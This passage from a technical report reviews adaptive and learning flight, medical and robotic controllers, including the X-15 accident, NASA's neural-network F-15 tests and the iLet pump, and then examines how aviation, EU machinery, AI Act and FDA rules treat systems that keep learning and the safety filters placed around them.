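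The system flew 65 times. It helped most during reentry, when it stopped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s did. In denser air, pilots rated the two systems about the same, because fixed gains already damped the motion well enough.

The adaptation also hid information from the pilot. Lowering the landing gear normally changes an aircraft's balance, which confirms to the pilot that the gear has moved. The controller cancelled this change, and pilots were uneasy about losing the cue. They also generally didn't notice when electronic parts broke, partly because the gains compensated.

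K was often wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's own commands could push it too low. It could also stay too high during reentry, because slack in the control linkage delayed the oscillation that should have reduced it. On two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so K rose beyond the stable range. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control used up all their movement, so the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

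K's fixed upper and lower limits could not prevent this. If denser air makes the tail four times as effective, the highest stable gain falls to roughly a quarter of its earlier value, so a gain that suits thin air can be unstable at lower altitude.

### The accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967, the X-15 with an adaptive controller broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) traces the accident to an experiment in a wingtip pod. One minute after launch, the experiment's motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported a computer malfunction and then the loss of pitch and roll damping. The aircraft drifted sideways and went into a spin.

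The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, diving upside down. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began to swing the tail surfaces between their limits at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to switch off the adaptive controller when he changed to manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation. He did not, but he had an extremely high workload and unreliable instruments. They also find that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it when they saw clear signs of malfunction.

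Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky had earlier put more of the blame on the control algorithm in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The original controller lost control of the aircraft, while a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the flight. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

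That claim goes too far, because Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data and reconstructed the events from radio transcripts. They assumed the 80% loss, and their simulated aircraft never came out of its spin, though the real one did. A better algorithm might have prevented the final oscillation, but it would not have fixed the instrument failures. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) uses reconstructed flight data and attributes the accident to electrical, instrument and control failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

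*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace flight to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The adaptive controller planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

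### Neural networks that learned in flight

NASA later tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15. Tech Briefs reported that in the first flights, completed in April 1999, a network trained beforehand supplied aerodynamic values that the control system used to calculate its gains.

In 2006, networks learned during the flight itself. They were tiny. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe one network each for pitch, roll and yaw, with 23 weights in total. Each network added a correction to the ordinary controller's command:

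correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ.

The inputs b were mainly pilot commands, control errors and measurements of the aircraft's motion. Every 0.0125 seconds, the system changed each weight in proportion to the current error and the corresponding input. A damping term restrained the weights' growth, and each weight had a cap. The system did not adapt to errors below a threshold.

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, so engineers had to assume the computer might suddenly send an extreme command. Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated this failure in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. A monitor that disengaged the network when the aircraft reached 6 g acted too late, and momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below the monitor's limit.

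They therefore added a "floating limiter", which checked the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. The command could change freely within a window, but the window could move only slowly. This allowed small, fast corrections and large, gradual ones. If the command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed the command and stopped the network's learning. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch or 0.25 seconds in roll, the conventional controller took over. In the simulated failure, the limiter kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

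The limiter also worked well in flight. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report no needless disengagements during normal flying and a few during aggressive flying.

The learning was less successful. To imitate damage, the researchers froze the left half of the horizontal tail, so that pulling the stick back made the aircraft roll even more than it pitched. Two pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated how easily they could hold their position precisely, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst):

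| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| 2 degrees off | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| 4 degrees off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

In the two cases rated 7, Pilot B's corrections kept the aircraft swinging instead of steadying it, a problem called pilot-induced oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it mainly to one weight that fed roll commands into pitch. A larger value for one of the roll weights would have offset the problem, but that weight did not adapt because the roll errors were below the learning threshold. A lower threshold might have fixed this, but it could have made the system too sensitive.

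The caps on the weights did not prevent the oscillation, just as the limits on K had not kept the X-15 stable. But the fault was easy to find because there were few weights. The researchers put the recorded values into a linear model and changed one weight at a time. This method would be far less informative for a network with millions of weights.

The pilots were learning too. When Pilot A first flew with the tail surface frozen in its normal position and the network off, he rated the aircraft 5. His rating for the same failure improved to 3 on a later flight. Both pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, which may also have changed what the network learned.

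Bomben and colleagues add that the system needed a lot of tuning for this particular aircraft, which they say contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures. But the network did not make the undamaged aircraft harder to fly. Burken, Hanson and colleagues later developed improved versions in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. They say the earlier flights showed potential when the aircraft had become less stable, but little or no benefit when a control surface had failed.

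### A filter over a pilot, and new controllers between flights

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a safety filter that involves no learning. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it in 2014, and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns.

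Its designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they may switch the system off if it intervenes needlessly. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who had seen the danger would already have pulled up. Counting saves is not enough to judge how well this works, because the count leaves out needless interventions and the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

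Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for research. DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported in 2024 that the aircraft had made 21 test flights with such controllers between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Engineers trained the controllers in simulation and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. Two safety pilots on board could take over, but did not need to during the dogfights.

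This was a fast version of the repeated rounds described earlier, with flight limits that did not depend on what the controller had learned. The flights are good evidence that a team can update learned controllers quickly between uses, but they did not test learning during flight.

### Insulin doses that adapt to the patient

The iLet, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, adjusts its dosing to each person over time in everyday use. It starts with only the user's body weight, then reads a glucose sensor and chooses a dose every five minutes. Users tell it roughly how large each meal is, but do not count carbohydrates.

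In 2022, the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published a randomised trial of the pump in 326 people aged 6 to 79. For 13 weeks, 219 of them used the iLet, while the other 107 kept their usual insulin treatment and used a continuous glucose sensor. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months:

| | iLet | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
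| Glycated haemoglobin at the start | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Glycated haemoglobin after 13 weeks | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years | 17.7 | 10.8 |

The improvement in blood sugar is clear, but the safety result is less certain. The rates of severe lows, in which the person needs someone else's help, correspond to only about ten events with the iLet and three with usual treatment. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

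This is stronger evidence than the simulated artificial pancreas can provide, because it comes from patients and includes a control group. But the trial compared the whole device with usual treatment. Without a group whose iLet settings stayed fixed after the first weeks, it cannot show how much of the benefit came from continued adaptation.

### What the successful cases leave out

Test teams choose conditions in which they expect to succeed. NASA had planned to test the F-15's networks at supersonic speed but dropped this because of design difficulties and limited resources. Larson and colleagues report that engineers simulated a sudden network failure at half-second intervals throughout each planned manoeuvre. If the load exceeded 80% of the aircraft's design limit, they did not fly that manoeuvre unless further analysis cleared it. Bomben and colleagues also excluded larger tail failures,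 because a sudden return to the ordinary controller would have jolted the aircraft too much. These precautions were sensible, but they mean that the flights provide little evidence about severe damage, where adaptation would matter most.

The samples are also small. By the same calculation as for the spill trials, 21 X-62A flights without an accident would be compatible with an accident rate of up to 13% per flight. The safety pilots and careful preparation make the true risk much lower, but the flight count alone is not enough evidence of that.

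Published cases are probably a favourable sample too, because a company that abandons an adaptive controller after poor tests has little reason to write about it. The X-15's faults are well documented partly because its last adaptive flight ended in a fatal accident, which led to a government investigation. Before that flight, the adaptive system had flown 64 times without losing an aircraft, although engineers had already seen in the simulator that its gain could rise too high.

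## Do the rules allow a controller to keep learning in use?

Regulators generally approve one particular version of a controller. Its developer may retrain it and release a new version, but must either test that version again or have the change approved in advance. A controller that updates itself continuously is harder to approve, because by the time anyone has tested a version, another has replaced it. This was the position in December 2026:

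| Rules | Learned part that stays frozen | Learned part that changes in use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Criteria agreed for each project | Still a research topic | Roadmap from 2024 |
| EU aviation | Guidance and proposed specifications | Outside the 2024 guidance | Rulemaking planned to 2027 |
| EU machinery | Independent assessment may be needed if it ensures safety | Independent assessment if it ensures safety | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
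| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale | Changes set out in advance need no new assessment | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US medical devices | Authorisation before sale | Allowed within an authorised change plan | In force |

### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, lets manufacturers retrain learned AI on data collected in service, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. The time this takes limits how often they can update the AI.

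Even a frozen network doesn't fit the usual approval process. Engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a requirement for the whole aircraft, which nobody can do for thousands of network weights. The FAA therefore works out criteria with each applicant and encourages companies to start with functions whose failure would do little harm. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

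Nobody can qualify every version of a system that keeps learning, so its developer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA suggests that this may require new regulations, such as rules on active monitoring or repeated certification. It gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest research stage for more than three years.

Machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers models trained offline and frozen before approval. The second issue, from March 2024, leaves out online learning. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to the separate branches of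 aviation. EASA also expects evidence of configuration control, which is difficult to provide if every aircraft's controller is learning something different, because it means keeping track of exactly which version is in use.

Aviation has had an industry standard for safety filters since 2017. ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, describes how to put a monitor and a fallback around a function that is too complex to assure by ordinary means. The monitor and fallback must meet the level of assurance required for the hazard, but the complex function can meet a lower one.

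The FAA still treats the use of safety filters with AI as a research topic. In its roadmap, it asks whether the monitor's model is correct, how confident engineers can be in the fallback, and why the fallback isn't the main controller if it can guarantee safety. Often the answer to the last question is that the fallback only brakes, so it can't do the main controller's job. The question is harder for a car in fast traffic, where stopping can also be dangerous.

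### Machinery

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an independent assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The requirement also covers such systems when built into a machine.

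The answer depends on whether the learned part ensures safety. Suppose a warehouse rover has a learned controller and a conventional filter that stops it from hitting people. The filter performs the safety function. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) may require independent assessment if the filter is itself a neural network that learned which actions are safe, but it exempts software that cannot learn or evolve. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep the filter conventional and confine learning to the controller.

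Some rules still apply to a learned controller. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. A safety filter is an obvious way to enforce the first requirement.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells certification services, argues that the term includes networks that were trained beforehand and then frozen. The Regulation's stated reasons for stricter assessment support this reading, since they include opacity and dependence on data, which also apply to frozen networks. But the exemption for software "incapable of learning or evolving" could cover a network whose weights can no longer change. Until the European Commission or a court settles the question, a manufacturer with a frozen learned filter would be wise to plan for an independent assessment.

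A change made after sale needs a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that calls for significant new protective measures. The original risk assessment must cover planned software updates and any intended changes in the machine's behaviour. A manufacturer that planned monthly retraining and assessed its risks could therefore retrain the machine without a new assessment each time. If a warehouse operator retrained the rover to use ramps, and the ramps then needed barriers, the operator would have to get the rover reassessed.

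### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a rover that avoids a corridor collects no data that could show the corridor is safe.

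These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that keeps retraining an older system will have to judge when the changes become significant.

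The same law takes machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until those requirements apply, learning machines may spend up to a year and a half under the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, without the more detailed ones for AI.

The law also changes the AI Act's definition of a "safety component". A part now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A filter meets the first condition. A learned controller whose sole purpose is to drive the rover faster could meet only the second. Its manufacturer might argue that a failure would not be dangerous because the filter would catch it. The controller's legal status would then depend on how good the filter is.

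### Change plans for medical devices

The United States has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. In 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

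A plan has three parts. Suppose the manufacturer of an artificial pancreas wants to retrain its dosing network every six months on data from its users:

1. The description of modifications states what will change. Here it would be the network's weights, with the same glucose sensor and the same group of patients as before. It also states whether every device gets the same update or each one adapts to its user.
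2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the network, test it and install the update. It has to set pass marks in advance, for instance that patients must spend no more time with dangerously low blood sugar than they did with the authorised version. The test data must be separate from the training data.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

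The manufacturer can install the retrained network if it passes; otherwise the old version stays in use. Comparing every update with the authorised version, rather than with the previous update, also prevents drift. A change outside the plan, such as extending the device to younger children, would generally need a new application.

The guidance also covers updates that software installs automatically, so a plan could in principle allow a device to learn by itself. But each update would have to pass the agreed tests, so this would be closer to rapid, repeated retraining than to a network that changes with every measurement. The iLet insulin pump avoids the problem because its formula for adapting to the user is part of the authorised device, and only a few settings change.

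### What credit can a filter earn?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Its standards require engineers to show that they have reduced risk to an acceptable level. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, express the risk as a product:

risk = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

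R is how often the system behaves hazardously, P₁ is the probability that this leads to a critical event, P₂ is the probability that nothing can then prevent harm, and P₃ is the probability that the harm is severe. A filter mainly reduces P₂. It would reduce P₂ to zero if it had a perfect model, perfect measurements and a complete list of hazards, but Hess and colleagues acknowledge that real filters can only make P₂ smaller.

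They also find that filters fit newer standards, which recommend monitoring AI continuously and having a conventional backup ready. This gives a filter a recognised place in a safety case, but doesn't settle how much less evidence the learned controller then needs.

Existing standards allow this kind of trade. In the car industry, ISO 26262 lets engineers split a requirement at the strictest level between one part that meets that level and another developed under ordinary quality management. In aviation, the guideline ARP4754A lets one part meet the strictest level, A, while a second meets a lower one, though no lower than C if a joint failure would be catastrophic. Both require the two parts to be sufficiently independent, which would be difficult for a filter and a learned controller that use the same camera.

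Engineers would also need evidence of how often the filter fails in real conditions, and evidence that its failure set includes every relevant hazard. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a class of similar situations, but they describe the actual reduction as an open question. Proving that a safe set is valid can take as much work as validating the controller, so a filter might save no work for a controller that never changes. The filter is easier to justify if the same proof covers many updates.

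### Certifying the filter instead of the learner

The argument for this approach follows from the theorem at the start of the report. A sound filter keeps the machine safe whatever the learned controller proposes, so a regulator could certify the filter once and let the developer update the controller freely. The argument is correct if P₂ is exactly zero, because the risk is then zero however large R becomes.

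If P₂ is merely small, updates matter, because they can change how often the machine needs its filter and in which states. Suppose a warehouse accepts at most one severe injury per million hours of rover operation:

| | Dangerous proposals per hour (R) | Person in the way (P₁) | Harm not prevented (P₂) | Injury is severe (P₃) | Severe injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
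| Filter, original controller | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 in 5 million hours |
| Update that relies on the filter to brake | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 hours |
| Update that takes the rover onto wet ramps | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 in 250,000 hours |

The filter is the same in the last three rows, but neither update meets the target. After the first update, the controller proposes dangerous actions 100 times as often as before. After the second, it proposes them no more often than before, but in places where the filter's model of the brakes is less accurate.

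Despite this objection, the filter still helps with certification because it makes the test that each update needs short enough to be practical. With P₂ at 0.001, the rover meets its target as long as the controller makes no more than one dangerous proposal every 20 hours. If an updated controller ran for 60 hours without making a dangerous proposal, engineers could be 95% confident that it was within this limit. Showing directly that severe injuries are rarer than one in a million hours would take three million hours without a severe injury.

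The figure for P₂ needs its own evidence. Showing that the filter fails in fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous situations takes about 3,000 staged trials without a failure, and those trials have to resemble the situations in which the updated controller will need the filter. A change plan could therefore allow an update only if the filter intervenes no more often than an agreed limit, and only in the kinds of places where engineers have already tested it. An update that sent the rover onto wet ramps would break the second condition, and engineers would have to run new trials of the filter there before the update could go into use.
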